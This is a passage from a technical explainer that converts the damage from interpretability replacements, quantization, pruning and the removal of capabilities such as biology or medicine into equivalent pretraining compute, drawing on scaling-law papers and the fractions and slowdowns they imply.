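| All, at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% | 1.2 |
| Each at a random strength between its importance and 1 | 2.84 | 26.9% | 3.7 |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% | 8.5 |
| Only those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% | 8.8 |
| Each at a strength equal to its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% | 10.6 |
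| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% | 12.5 |

The 82.4% is for the model with every subcomponent at full strength. The subcomponents don't add up exactly to the original weights, and the researchers keep the difference in a leftover term that they omit from all these tests. Here, that omission is the only damage. The model isn't simplified, because it still uses thousands of subcomponents on every token, far too many for a person to follow.

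Random masks are a stricter test because a subcomponent that doesn't matter should be harmless at any strength. But subcomponents with zero importance still run at half strength on average, so the model keeps much of what is supposed to be unnecessary. Running only the 205 or so subcomponents with importance above zero is much closer to what people usually mean by an explanation, and it recovers 11.8%.

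Bushnaq and colleagues know of only one other method with a published figure, the GPT-4 autoencoder, which recovers 10% with one layer replaced. Their own method recovers between 8% and 27% with every layer decomposed, so they conclude that it compares favourably. The 27% shouldn't be in that comparison, because a TopK autoencoder deletes everything outside its k latents. Its nearest counterparts are the tests that delete unimportant subcomponents, where their method recovers 8.0 to 11.8%, about the same as the GPT-4 result.

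The new method still replaced far more of the network at once, which counts in its favour because errors in early layers feed into later ones. But the two target models are so different that it's hard to say how much. A loss increase of 0.23 nats leaves 11.8% of the compute in the four-layer model, but would leave 1.4% in the stronger model of the Chinchilla example. The authors also warn that the two targets may not have been equally close to compute-optimal. The new method's training objective was also much closer to the loss that determines the score, because its subcomponents learned to reproduce the model's final predictions, whereas the GPT-4 autoencoder learned only to reproduce activations.

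The same paper also includes a more informative comparison, on a single target. The researchers replaced all four of the model's MLP layers with transcoders, which are networks that imitate a layer's input–output behaviour using sparse latents. For a given number of active parts, the transcoders raised the loss more than parameter decomposition's subcomponents did, under three ways of counting parts. The researchers concede that this comparison is arguably unfair to the transcoders, which were trained to match activations. When both methods had matching objectives, the subcomponents no longer had a clear advantage, although parameter decomposition held up better on objectives it hadn't been trained for. Parameter decomposition is therefore competitive on a small model, but how much of a large model it would preserve is unknown.

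### Models that are interpretable from the start

Developers can train a model that is easier to interpret instead of explaining a finished one, but it will predict worse for its compute. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every optimizer step. In the sparsest models only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections.

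For each of 20 simple coding tasks, they then looked for the smallest circuit (a set of connected neurons and channels) that could do the task. One model closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark using 12 nodes and 9 connections. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model with the same pretraining loss.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more compute, for both training and use, than dense models of comparable capability. That is a recovered fraction of 0.1 to 1%, an order-of-magnitude figure rather than a reading from a fitted curve. Some of the inefficiency comes from hardware. An H100, a common AI chip, can do about 989 trillion operations a second in the units that multiply dense blocks of numbers, and about 60 trillion in the rest of the chip. Scattered zeros don't suit the faster units. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues expect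 that sparse models will never match dense ones in efficiency, even on specialized chips, but they think better software and training methods could reduce the gap considerably.

Taken at face value, this is 10 to 100 times worse than the GPT-4 autoencoder. But the sparse model leaves nothing unexplained, because researchers study the model itself and can inspect every weight. The developer also bears the whole loss, whereas the 90% loss for GPT-4 exists only in the spliced copy and users keep the undamaged model. To get some of the benefits of both, the researchers trained sparse models alongside an existing dense one, with linear maps that translate between their activations. Changing the channel that encodes quotation mark type in a sparse model then made the dense model much more likely to use the other type. These results are preliminary, and a year later *Understanding AI from the Inside*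 (2026) still describes weight-sparse training as requiring much more compute than ordinary training and as hard to extend beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters.

Weaker forms of built-in interpretability may reduce performance much less. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes a layer of labelled concepts between the body of a transformer and its output, so that each prediction is a sum of contributions from concepts plus a remainder. The company trained models with and without this layer at several compute budgets and reports a small penalty that stays fixed as scale increases.

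However, its fitted curves don't give a believable recovered fraction. For ordinary next-token models, the estimated irreducible loss on the same text is 1.86 nats without the concept layer and 1.19 with it. If both estimates were right, a large enough model would predict better because of the constraint. Guide Labs notes a bias in the small models, where the concept layer makes up most of the parameters (about 89% at the smallest size, compared with 4% in its 8-billion-parameter model). The results are some evidence against a growing penalty, but the transformer below the concept layer is no easier to interpret than any other.

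### Good predictions from the wrong mechanism

The recovered fraction of compute means little without a count of the replacement's active parts and some evidence that people can understand them. An exact copy of a model recovers 100% of the compute but doesn't explain how the model works. Less obvious replacements have the same problem. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active latent could reconstruct every possible activation perfectly by having a separate latent for each.

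Even a sparse, readable replacement can predict well for the wrong reasons. If two parts of a model push a prediction equally in opposite directions, deleting both changes nothing. A test that removes all the supposedly unimportant parts together will then pass, even though each of the two affects the output. Bushnaq and colleagues check for this by searching for whichever strengths of the unimportant subcomponents do the most harm. After 20 steps of search, the predictions differ from the original model's by 0.83 nats of KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and after 160 steps they differ by 25 nats. The harshest test in the table above raises the loss by only 0.31 nats. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness isn't necessarily desirable, but the 11.8% evidently depends on switching the unimportant parts off in a particular way.

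One replacement can also match a model's predictions better than another while matching its internal activations less well. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) pruned the MLP neurons of Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, and corrected the output with a trained linear map. The pruned neurons preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, but reconstructed the layer's output much less accurately. A measure based on loss would rank the pruned neurons higher and miss whatever else the transcoders had captured.

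Adding a score for how readable the latents are doesn't help either. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models with random weights. In many settings, the latents had readability and reconstruction scores similar to those of latents from trained models. Many responded to only one or a few distinct tokens, so they probably reflected patterns in the text rather than anything the model had computed. The recovered fraction can't reveal this, because a random model predicts very badly with or without the autoencoder. Even in a trained model, a high recovered fraction and readable latents could come partly from patterns in the text.

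More direct tests intervene on the parts of an explanation or compare them with a known answer. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues froze everything outside a circuit at its average value and found that the circuit could still do its task. Removing the circuit badly damaged the full model's performance. A stricter test would replace the parts outside the circuit with values from other passages, and in early experiments this was much harder for their circuits to pass. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses a model whose MLP layers add up a known set of vectors on each token, so researchers can check whether a method finds them. Transcoders imitated the layers better than sparse autoencoders there, with 3.8 times less reconstruction error, and also described them more accurately, with vectors about 50% more similar to the true ones.

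## What do quantization and pruning cost in pretraining compute?

Moderate quantization and pruning remove little of a model's equivalent pretraining compute. By the best-known compression law, a compute-optimal model trained with 4-bit weights keeps the equivalent of about 92% of its pretraining compute, and one trained with half its weights at zero keeps about 87%. The interpretability replacements kept about a tenth. The same compression removes a larger share from models trained on far more text than is compute-optimal, which include most widely used small models. Compression papers rarely give these percentages because they measure damage in parameters, so readers have to convert the figures themselves.

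### Rounding during and after training

Quantization software divides a group of numbers by a shared scale and rounds each result to the nearest value the format can express. The 4-bit format MXFP4 can express 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with either sign, and 32 neighbouring numbers share a scale. One very large number in the group forces a large scale, so the small numbers round to zero. NVFP4, a newer format from the chip maker NVIDIA, loses less because it uses groups of 16 and more precise scales.

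Quantization after training takes the least compute, but the model isn't trained to work with rounded weights. In quantization-aware training, the model makes its predictions with rounded weights (and sometimes rounded activations) while the optimizer updates a full-precision copy, so the model learns weights that still work after rounding. This saves memory when people use the model, but it doesn't make training more efficient. Low-precision training does make training more efficient, because it also rounds the numbers in the backward pass, the computation that works out how each weight should change.

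Pruning, which sets weights to zero or deletes whole parts, can also happen during training or afterwards.

### The effective parameter multiplier

Frantar, Evci and colleagues (2025), in *Compression Scaling Laws*, proposed one law for quantization and pruning during training:

L(N, D, C) = A_N / (N·eff(C))^b + A_D / D^d + E.

Here C is the type of compression, not compute. The law is the Chinchilla law with the parameter count N replaced by N·eff(C), where eff(C) is the effective parameter multiplier. If the multiplier is 0.8, a compressed model with 1 billion parameters predicts as well as an uncompressed one with 800 million trained on the same number of tokens.

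They trained Llama-style models from scratch on web text, with about 20 tokens per parameter, and fitted a multiplier for each kind of compression. The multiplier is 0.923 for 4-bit weights and still 0.466 for 1-bit weights, which can take only two values. Rounding the activations as well lowers it much further, to 0.747 at 4 bits and 0.067 at 1 bit. The multiplier for pruning is 0.871 with half the weights at zero and 0.622 with three quarters at zero.

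The pruning figures are relative to all the parameters, including those set to zero. A model with half its weights set to zero therefore predicts as well as a dense model with 87% of its total parameter count.

Panferov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Compressed Representations*, found that the multiplier for a model that is both sparse and quantized is roughly the product of the separate multipliers. Half-sparse weights in 4 bits would then have a multiplier of 0.871 × 0.923, or about 0.80. The researchers also predict multipliers without training a model for each format, by measuring the error when a format stores random numbers from a bell curve and using a fitted function to convert this error into a multiplier.

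### Converting parameters into compute

Suppose a model's reducible loss R consists of P nats from its limited number of parameters and T nats from its limited number of tokens. With the Chinchilla exponent of 0.34 for parameters, a multiplier m raises the loss by

ΔL = P·(m^(−0.34) − 1) ≈ −0.34·P·ln m.

The small-damage formula for the recovered fraction is exp(−ΔL / (aR)), where *a* is the exponent of the compute-optimal frontier. Substituting ΔL gives

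recovered fraction ≈ m^(0.34·P / (aR)).

At the compute-optimal point, 0.34·P equals aR, so the exponent is 1 and the recovered fraction is m. This also follows without the algebra, because the compressed model predicts as well as an ordinary model with mN parameters trained on D tokens, which would take m times the compute to train. That ordinary model has slightly too few parameters for its data. A developer with the same compute could train a slightly better model, so the true fraction is slightly below m.

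For a compute-optimal model with R = 0.25 nats, P is 0.113 and T is 0.137. A multiplier of 0.8 raises the loss by 0.0089 nats, and the exact formula gives a recovered fraction of 79.6%.

An overtrained model has seen more tokens than is compute-optimal for its size. Suppose its reducible loss is also 0.25 nats, but with 0.20 from parameters and 0.05 from tokens. Most of the loss comes from having too few parameters, so losing parameters does more damage. The same multiplier of 0.8 raises the loss by 0.0158 nats, and the recovered fraction is 67%.

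That 67% is a share of the compute that a compute-optimal model would need to match the undamaged model. The overtrained model itself used 6.8 times that full amount. The damage is larger when measured on the overtrained model's own training curve, where the number of parameters is fixed and only the number of tokens can change. Raising the loss by 0.0158 nats, to that of the damaged model, would mean training on just 38% of the tokens. For the compute-optimal model, the frontier and the training curve both give 80%.

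The table applies this conversion to the multipliers of Frantar and colleagues.

| Compression during training | Multiplier | Recovered fraction, compute-optimal model | Recovered fraction, overtrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | 0.923 | 92% | 87% |
| 2-bit weights | 0.702 | 69% | 53% |
| 1-bit weights | 0.466 | 44% | 25% |
| 8-bit weights and activations | 0.857 | 86% | 76% |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 0.747 | 74% | 59% |
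| 2-bit weights and activations | 0.289 | 25% | 10% |
| 1-bit weights and activations | 0.067 | 3.4% | 0.6% |
| Half the weights at zero | 0.871 | 87% | 78% |
| Three quarters of the weights at zero | 0.622 | 61% | 43% |

### How constant is the multiplier?

The multiplier depends on the rounding method as much as on the number of bits. Castro, Panferov and colleagues (2025), in *Quartet*, tried several ways of rounding to the same 4-bit format in the forward pass. The multiplier was 0.44 with random rounding up or down, 0.61 with rounding to the nearest value, and 0.65 with a method that also spreads out large values and chooses the scale to minimize the error. The method also explains why the table's 0.857 for 8 bits looks low. Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining*, fitted about 0.985 for a modern 8-bit format.

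The estimate also depends on the formula that researchers fit. Maskey, Eichenberg and colleagues (2026), in *1-Bit Wonder*, trained models of 0.8 to 3.9 billion parameters with quantized weights and assumed that the multiplier follows a fixed curve, 1 − e^(−bits/γ). Their fitted curve gives about 0.72 for 4-bit weights in their best format, compared with the 0.923 of Frantar and colleagues. A compute-optimal model with 4-bit weights would therefore recover about 72% of its compute by the first estimate and 92% by the second. Part of this gap, perhaps much of it, probably comes from the curve rather than the models. Panferov and colleagues found that the curve fits badly at higher precision because it also has to follow the collapse in quality at the lowest bit widths.

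The more serious objection is that no single number will do, even for one method. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training*, ran 268 training experiments, most of them on models of 74 to 595 million parameters with 10 to 100 billion tokens. They fitted the rise in loss directly:

ΔL = k·D^(γ_D)·(log₂ G)^(γ_G) / N^(γ_N).

G is the number of values that share a scale. For 4-bit weights and activations, k is 0.158, γ_D is 0.0745, γ_G is 0.778 and γ_N is 0.219. More tokens and larger groups therefore increase the damage, and more parameters reduce it. In the law of Frantar and colleagues, damage also falls with model size, but it doesn't depend on the number of tokens.

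Chen and colleagues also fitted the ordinary scaling law for their models, so their damage formula can be converted into both a multiplier and a recovered fraction. The results below are calculated from their constants.

| Parameters | Tokens | Group size | Rise in loss (nats) | Implied multiplier | Recovered fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 595 million | 10 billion | 128 | 0.048 | 0.75 | 75% |
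| 595 million | 100 billion | 128 | 0.057 | 0.71 | 64% |
| 74 million | 100 billion | 128 | 0.090 | 0.75 | 64% |
| 595 million | 100 billion | 32 | 0.044 | 0.77 | 70% |
| 595 million | 100 billion | 256 | 0.064 | 0.69 | 61% |

The first row is close to compute-optimal, and its multiplier of 0.75 matches the 0.747 of Frantar and colleagues. With ten times as many tokens, the recovered fraction falls from 75% to 64%. Even with a constant multiplier it would fall to 68%, because the model is now overtrained. The change in the multiplier accounts for the other 4 points.

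The larger and smaller models both keep the equivalent of 64% of their pretraining compute, even though the larger model's loss increases by over a third less in nats. The percentages match because the larger model has less reducible loss to begin with.

Frantar and colleagues tested whether the multiplier depends on data by repeating two of their sweeps with twice the tokens, and found virtually identical curves. But doubling the tokens raises the damage by only 5% in the formula above, and by 12% in the version for weights alone. For 4-bit weights in a 595-million-parameter model, 12% is less than 0.002 nats, too little to notice on a plot of total loss. The two papers therefore conflict less than they seem to. Over a wider range of token counts, Chen and colleagues' formula predicts the damage from 4-bit weights with an average error of 5.2%, compared with 19.3% for constant multipliers.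 When activations are quantized too, the errors are 4.7% and 8.5%.

Much of the damage comes from quantizing the input to the last matrix in each MLP layer. This input contains a few extreme values, which 4-bit formats handle poorly. When Chen and colleagues kept it at 8 bits, the increase in loss was 43% smaller for groups of 256. That would raise the recovered fraction in the last row of the table from 61% to 75%.

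These percentages exclude the savings from compression. Maskey and colleagues compared models that take up the same memory: 4 billion parameters at 16 bits, 12 billion at 4 bits and 31 billion at 1 bit. The 1-bit model did best on tasks that required writing an answer. By their fitted curve, a 1-bit weight provides less than a third of the effective capacity of a 16-bit weight, but about four times as much per bit of memory.

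### Quantizing a finished model

After training, a model can't adapt to the rounding, and in 2024 the outlook for this cheaper method seemed poor. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 models, quantized them, and found that the damage followed

ΔL = C_T·(D^(γ_D) / N^(γ_N))·e^(−bits/γ_post).

The exponents for tokens and parameters were similar, so the damage depended mainly on tokens per parameter. Their explanation was that a model packs more information into its weights as it trains on more data, so the same rounding destroys more.

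This has an odd consequence. More training lowers the loss before quantization but increases the damage from it, and at some point the second effect wins. With the Chinchilla exponent of 0.28 for tokens, one more step of training makes the quantized model worse when

γ_D·ΔL > 0.28·T.

For the overtrained model above, T is 0.05 nats. If γ_D is 0.5 (an invented value), further pretraining is harmful once quantization raises the loss by more than 0.028 nats. The developer then uses more compute but gets a quantized model with less equivalent compute. Kumar and colleagues saw this in small models with very high ratios of tokens to parameters.

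Later work attributed quantization damage more to the learning rate than to the data. In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) quantized hundreds of checkpoints from open models with up to 32 billion parameters, trained on up to 15 trillion tokens. One of them, SmolLM3, trained at a constant learning rate for roughly 10 trillion tokens. Its quantization damage rose rapidly early on, stayed fairly steady for the rest of that period, then rose sharply when the developers lowered the learning rate at the end of training.

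Their controlled experiments support this. They trained a 160-million-parameter model on various amounts of data between about 10 and 100 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate at the end of each run, and the damage was about the same every time. When they repeated the earlier experiment with its original schedule, in which the learning rate falls gradually over the whole run, the damage grew with more data, as Kumar and colleagues had reported. With a constant rate and a late decay, it grew more slowly in a 70-million-parameter model and did not grow in the 160-million-parameter one.

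Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues suggest that lowering the learning rate moves the model to a point where a small change to the weights raises the loss more. Among runs with similar full-precision loss, those with higher learning rates were damaged less by quantization. Averaging several checkpoints also helped, and at 3 bits it could match or beat the usual learning-rate decay.

So there is no fixed number of tokens after which training backfires. But even if quantization always adds 0.02 nats to the loss, the share of compute lost grows with more training. The compute-optimal model with 0.25 nats of reducible loss recovers 61%. Training the same model on ten times as much text lowers its reducible loss to 0.185 nats and the recovered fraction to 51%. The quantized model still improves, but by less than the extra compute would suggest.

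### Pretraining in 4 bits

Low-precision training makes each operation faster, so it is worth using if the speedup outweighs the damage. If a format runs s times as fast and the recovered fraction is f, the format gives a net gain when s × f is more than 1.

Castro and colleagues' scaling law has a multiplier for parameters, which the forward pass determines, and another for tokens, which the backward pass determines. With all the main multiplications in MXFP4, these are 0.64 and 0.94 relative to an 8-bit baseline. The model therefore needs 1/0.94 times as many tokens, or about 6% more, to make up for rounding in the backward pass. At the compute-optimal point, the recovered fraction is the product of the two multipliers, about 60%. Castro and colleagues measured a training speed-up of up to about 1.8 times over 8 bits. Since 1.8 × 0.60 is 1.08, by this estimate the speed-up from 4-bit training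 only slightly outweighs the loss in efficiency.

In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), NVIDIA reports that MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens than NVFP4 to reach the same loss. At a fixed model size, an MXFP4 run is therefore equivalent to an NVFP4 run with about 74% of the compute. NVIDIA also trained a 12-billion-parameter model in NVFP4 on 10 trillion tokens. Its loss stayed within 1% of an 8-bit run's for most of training, and the gap grew to slightly more than 1.5% as the learning rate fell. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, the NVFP4 model scored 62.58% and the 8-bit model scored 62.62%.

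A loss gap of 1 or 2% corresponds to a significant amount of pretraining compute. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) gives final losses for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 160 billion tokens, which is close to the compute-optimal number for that size. The scaling law of Chen and colleagues predicts a reducible loss of about 0.49 nats for such a model. The recovered fractions below are rough because they use that figure, and each loss comes from a single batch of text.

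| Training method | Loss (nats) | Excess over 16-bit | Recovered fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2.365 | – | 100% |
| NVFP4, last four blocks in 16-bit | 2.385 | 0.87% | 76% |
| NVFP4, NVIDIA's software | 2.396 | 1.34% | 66% |
| Best MXFP4 version | 2.415 | 2.11% | 52% |
| Worst plain NVFP4 version | 2.433 | 2.88% | 42% |

Keeping the last four blocks at higher precision is worth 10 percentage points of compute. The ranking of methods can also change during a run. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) followed an 8-billion-parameter model to 1 trillion tokens and found that the order of the best methods settled only late in training. Short runs can therefore identify a method that fails outright, but not how much compute is lost with the methods that work.

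Researchers still disagree about whether the compute penalty from quantization rises with scale. If rounding only reduces the effective number of parameters and tokens, a developer can always compensate by adding more of both. Kim and colleagues argue that adding more cannot remove all of the damage. During training, a weight near the boundary between two rounded values can keep jumping from one to the other, and rounding can also push the updates consistently in the wrong direction. They therefore add one constant to the scaling law for the forward pass and another for the backward pass. For the best NVFP4 method, these constants are 0.015 and 0.008 nats, and the parameter multiplier is 0.92. When refitted to the published runs of Castro and colleagues, the new law had one eleventh of the old law's squared error on larger models.

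In experiments by Kim and colleagues, a 430-million-parameter model had a loss of 3.245 nats at 16 bits and 3.280 with the best 4-bit method. By their law, that is a recovered fraction of 82% at a budget of 3.3 × 10^19 FLOPs. The law projects 56% for a compute-optimal run of 10^22 FLOPs, which is about 60 times the compute of their largest run. They conclude that larger budgets call for higher precision. If NVFP4 were three times as fast as 16-bit training, and 8-bit 1.8 times as fast, the best choice would switch to 8 bits in the forward pass at around 10^20 FLOPs and in both passes at around 5 × 10^22. Kumar and colleagues had concluded that the best precision was 7 to 8 bits at any budget.

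The largest published test looks more favourable to 4 bits, but it measures only the effect of switching to 16 bits partway through training. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports taking checkpoints of an NVFP4 run at 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens and continuing from each in 16-bit precision. After 74 billion more tokens, the 16-bit branches were ahead of the 4-bit run by 0.33%, 0.34% and 0.03%. The gap to a model trained in 16 bits from the start could be larger, because each branch began from a model trained in 4 bits.

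A training curve can also make the lost compute look smaller than it is. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, trained a small model on 1 billion tokens of web text in both 16-bit and NVFP4, and the NVFP4 version finished with a loss about 2% higher. The 16-bit run had reached that loss with 5 to 6% of its tokens left, which suggests a recovered fraction of about 94%. But the learning rate was then in its final drop, when such readings come out too high. The law of Chen and colleagues gives roughly 80% for a 2% gap in a model of that size.

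Lu and Zhang inserted invented biographies into the training text and counted how many exposures a model needed before it could recall a fact from them. The NVFP4 model needed 1.52 times as many exposures as the 16-bit model after the same training, and still about 1.2 times as many when the two models had equal loss.

### Pruning and retraining

The interpretable sparse models in the previous section kept about 1 weight in 1,000 and lost at least 99% of their compute. Compression researchers usually remove only half or three quarters of the weights. Frantar and colleagues also obtained their multipliers under favourable conditions. They trained sparse models from scratch and chose again at every step which weights to set to zero, so a weight could return if it turned out to matter, and the rest of the network could adapt.

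These pruning methods let zeros fall almost anywhere, which ordinary chips can't exploit well. Chips can use a common pattern that requires two zeros in every four weights. In a 100-million-parameter model, this pattern gave a loss of 3.274 nats, compared with 3.223 for a looser pattern with the same number of zeros. By the law of Chen and colleagues, the extra 0.051 nats is equivalent to losing about another fifth of the compute.

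Pruning a finished model does more harm at first, because the remaining weights were trained to work with the removed ones. Benchmarks don't always show this harm, since some models can lose whole layers with little change in their scores. Retraining repairs much of the damage, but it produces a new model that has had more compute put into it, so the recovered fraction measures the effect of the deletion alone only if it is calculated before retraining.

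Suppose a developer removes half the parameters of the compute-optimal example model and retrains it until it predicts as well as a half-size model trained from scratch on the original number of tokens. Both models then have a reducible loss of 0.280 nats, so the recovered fraction is 48%. Training the half-size model from scratch would take 50% of the original compute. If retraining the pruned model takes 5% as many tokens (an invented figure), it uses 2.5% of the original compute, one-twentieth as much as training from scratch, and the damage is the same. But if the developer has no use for the large model, the compute spent training it counts too, and the pruned model takes 102.5% of the original compute in total, compared with 50% for the model trained from scratch.

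In 2023, Sheared LLaMA pruned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to 2.7 and 1.3 billion parameters and retrained the pruned models on 50 billion tokens. They beat open models of similar size on benchmarks, with about 3% of the compute needed to train such models from scratch. Llama 2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens, so retraining the 2.7-billion-parameter version took about 1% of the compute used to train the original. The 3% figure measures the compute used to make the small models, not a recovered fraction.

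NVIDIA's 2024 Minitron project shows that the compute saved by pruning depends heavily on whether the large model's training is counted. The project pruned a 15-billion-parameter model to 8 and 4 billion parameters, then trained the smaller models to imitate the original's predictions. Each needed up to 40 times fewer tokens than training from scratch. But the saving for the whole family of three models was only 1.8-fold, because the 15-billion-parameter model still had to be trained from scratch.

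## What does removing a capability cost, and how thoroughly is it removed?

Removing a subject during pretraining can cut a language model's equivalent compute on that subject to 5% or less while leaving about 95% or more on unrelated text. It often weakens the model on neighbouring subjects too. In one experiment, models with biology removed lost between 7% and 67% of their equivalent compute on medicine, chemistry and earth science, depending on the method. Suppressing a subject after training can look just as thorough, but a little fine-tuning restores most of the capability.

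### Why removal needs two prices

Any compute penalty from quantization or pruning is unwanted. A developer who removes a capability, however, wants a large penalty on the forget domain (the subject the model should be bad at) and as little penalty as possible on the retain domain (the subjects the method should leave alone).

Measuring only the removed topics can make a badly damaged model look like a success. Roland and colleagues trained small models on children's stories and compared six ways of making four story topics removable. DEMix, an older design that gives each topic its own MLP layers, recovered only 26% of the compute on the removed topics, while the other five methods recovered 69% or more. But DEMix also recovered only 25% on ordinary stories. Each set of layers has to learn basic English separately, some from very little text, so the model performs poorly on all topics.

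Editing a finished model to remove a capability may unavoidably harm its other knowledge. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026), which studies models that handle images as well as text, proves that going back to the version from before fine-tuning removes what the model learned in fine-tuning without harming other knowledge. There is no such version for something the model learned in pretraining, and under the proof's assumptions, forgetting it always lowers the score on other knowledge. The proof covers only updates that stay close to the original model. A model trained from scratch without the subject can do better on everything else.

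### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

In December 2025, Shilov and colleagues compared three ways of removing biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, and reported the damage from each as equivalent pretraining compute. They sorted the articles by topic with Wikipedia's classifier, and biology made up 3.7% of the tokens. One method, weak filtering, leaves out the biology articles. Another, strict filtering, also leaves out medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment, because those articles contain some biology.

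Their own method, selective gradient masking, keeps every article in the training data but controls which parameters each one updates. In each layer, it reserves one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP units for biology. Biology articles update only these reserved parameters. On a tenth of the other articles, the method switches the reserved parameters off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. The remaining articles train the whole network as usual. After training, the researchers set the reserved parameters to zero.

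Deleting parameters can make some tokens extremely improbable, which would inflate the forget penalty. The researchers therefore trained a small correction to each model's output before measuring the loss. The table gives the compute penalties.

| Test articles | Gradient masking | Weak filtering | Strict filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Medicine, chemistry, earth and environment | 38% | 7% | 67% |
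| General knowledge | 5% | −10% | −15% |

Gradient masking removed the most biology, leaving a quarter as much equivalent compute on that subject as strict filtering did. Weak filtering did less damage on both kinds of retained text. Its 7% loss on neighbouring subjects shows that biology articles help a model predict medical and chemical ones, so any method of removing biology would cause some of this loss.

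The negative penalties mean that the filtered models predict general text better than the unfiltered one, which would have needed 10% or 15% more compute to match them. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so the filtered ones read more general articles instead of the removed ones. This explains why the penalties are negative, but perhaps not why they are so large. Leaving out 3.7% of the tokens makes room for only about 4% more of everything else, so weak filtering should gain about 4%, not 10%. The other 6 points could come from capacity that the model no longer uses for biology, or from errors in the fitted curve. Given that uncertainty, the discrepancy between the paper's 5% and 6% figures for gradient masking hardly matters.

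Gradient masking has the advantage of tolerating missing labels. An article about a naturalist may contain biology but be labelled as biography, so a filter that sorts whole articles lets the biology through. Gradient masking first trains the reserved parameters to handle biology using labelled examples. Unlabelled biology then mostly updates the same parameters, because they already respond to it.

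Shilov and colleagues tested this by removing Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on English and Spanish stories. They left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. They measured leakage as the number of Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need in its training data to reach the same loss on Spanish. This is like equivalent compute, but measured in tokens of the forget domain. The leakage was 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled Spanish. For filtering it is 100% by definition, since the model trains normally on whatever the filter misses. Smaller models leaked more, which suggests that the method may improve with scale, but the largest model in that comparison had only 64 million parameters.

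Gradient masking could in principle yield two models from one training run: a full one for vetted biologists and a reduced one for everyone else. The version in the table can't do this because it never learned biology well. Its penalty on the subject was 85% even before the researchers deleted the reserved parameters. A looser version, which let biology data update more of the network, had a penalty of 30% before deletion and 88% after. That 88% penalty corresponds to a slowdown of about eightfold, compared with a hundredfold for the stricter version after deletion.

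### Removing medicine token by token

Removing whole documents to filter medical content out of web text discards a lot of non-medical text and still leaves medical facts scattered through the rest. The classifiers that Rathi and Radford used labeled at least one token as medical in about 77% of the documents in their training data. In the documents classified as medical, only about half of the tokens were medical.

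Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead. Loss masking leaves medical tokens in the input but doesn't train the model to predict them. Token removal also replaces them with a placeholder. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and measured the loss on medical research articles. At the largest size, token removal caused a slowdown of more than 7000-fold, compared with about 30-fold for document filtering. The recovered fractions are about 0.014% and 3.3%.

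Both slowdowns grew with model size. Roland and colleagues saw the same trend in filtered models of up to 5 billion parameters. They suggest that this is because a small model gets better at virology mostly by getting better at English, which it can learn from any text. A larger model has already learned most of that, so more of its improvement on virology would come from virology papers, which filtering removes.

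Filtering has to start early. In models of up to 521 million parameters, Rathi and Radford found that starting 40% of the way through training made filtering about ten times less effective. Filtering also depends on accurate labels. When they randomly flipped some of the classifier's decisions, even a small increase in errors noticeably weakened the filtering. A filter that removes more text than necessary can compensate for these errors if the model is large enough.

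The slowdown is calculated from the loss on medical text, which loss masking acts on directly, so it could exaggerate how much medical ability is gone. Rathi and Radford therefore also tested the 1.8-billion-parameter models on questions. After training on multiple-choice questions, the filtered models scored near chance on MedMCQA and MedQA-USMLE, two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering led to somewhat lower scores than document filtering on MedQA-USMLE and on the medical part of MMLU, but the scores showed nothing like the 230-fold difference between their slowdowns. A model that knows nothing still gets some answers right by guessing, so once scores reach chance, they can't reflect any further loss of knowledge.

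Written answers distinguished the models better. An AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4, rated replies to common health questions. Token filtering reduced the rate of correct replies by a factor of 10 according to the paper's text, and by up to 20 according to a caption. Document filtering had a smaller effect. For a question about how adults usually get botulism, the document-filtered model's answer gave food poisoning as a cause, while the answer from a model trained with loss masking gave bullying, peer pressure and social media. Exam scores outside medicine hardly changed, apart from a slight drop in biology with token filtering.

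### Do the largest slowdowns lie within the measured range?

The two most striking slowdowns, 7000-fold and 100-fold, are extrapolations. A slowdown is measured directly only if the researchers trained an undamaged model weak enough to match the damaged one. The table compares each slowdown with the range of compute that the undamaged models cover.

| Method and subject | Slowdown factor | Range of undamaged models | Within the range? |
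|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filtering, biology | 20 | 56-fold | yes |
| Strict filtering, biology | 25 | 56-fold | yes |
| Gradient masking, biology | 100 | 56-fold | no, by a factor of 1.8 |
| Document filtering, medicine | 30 | 890-fold | yes |
| Token removal, medicine | 7000 | 890-fold | no, by a factor of 8 |

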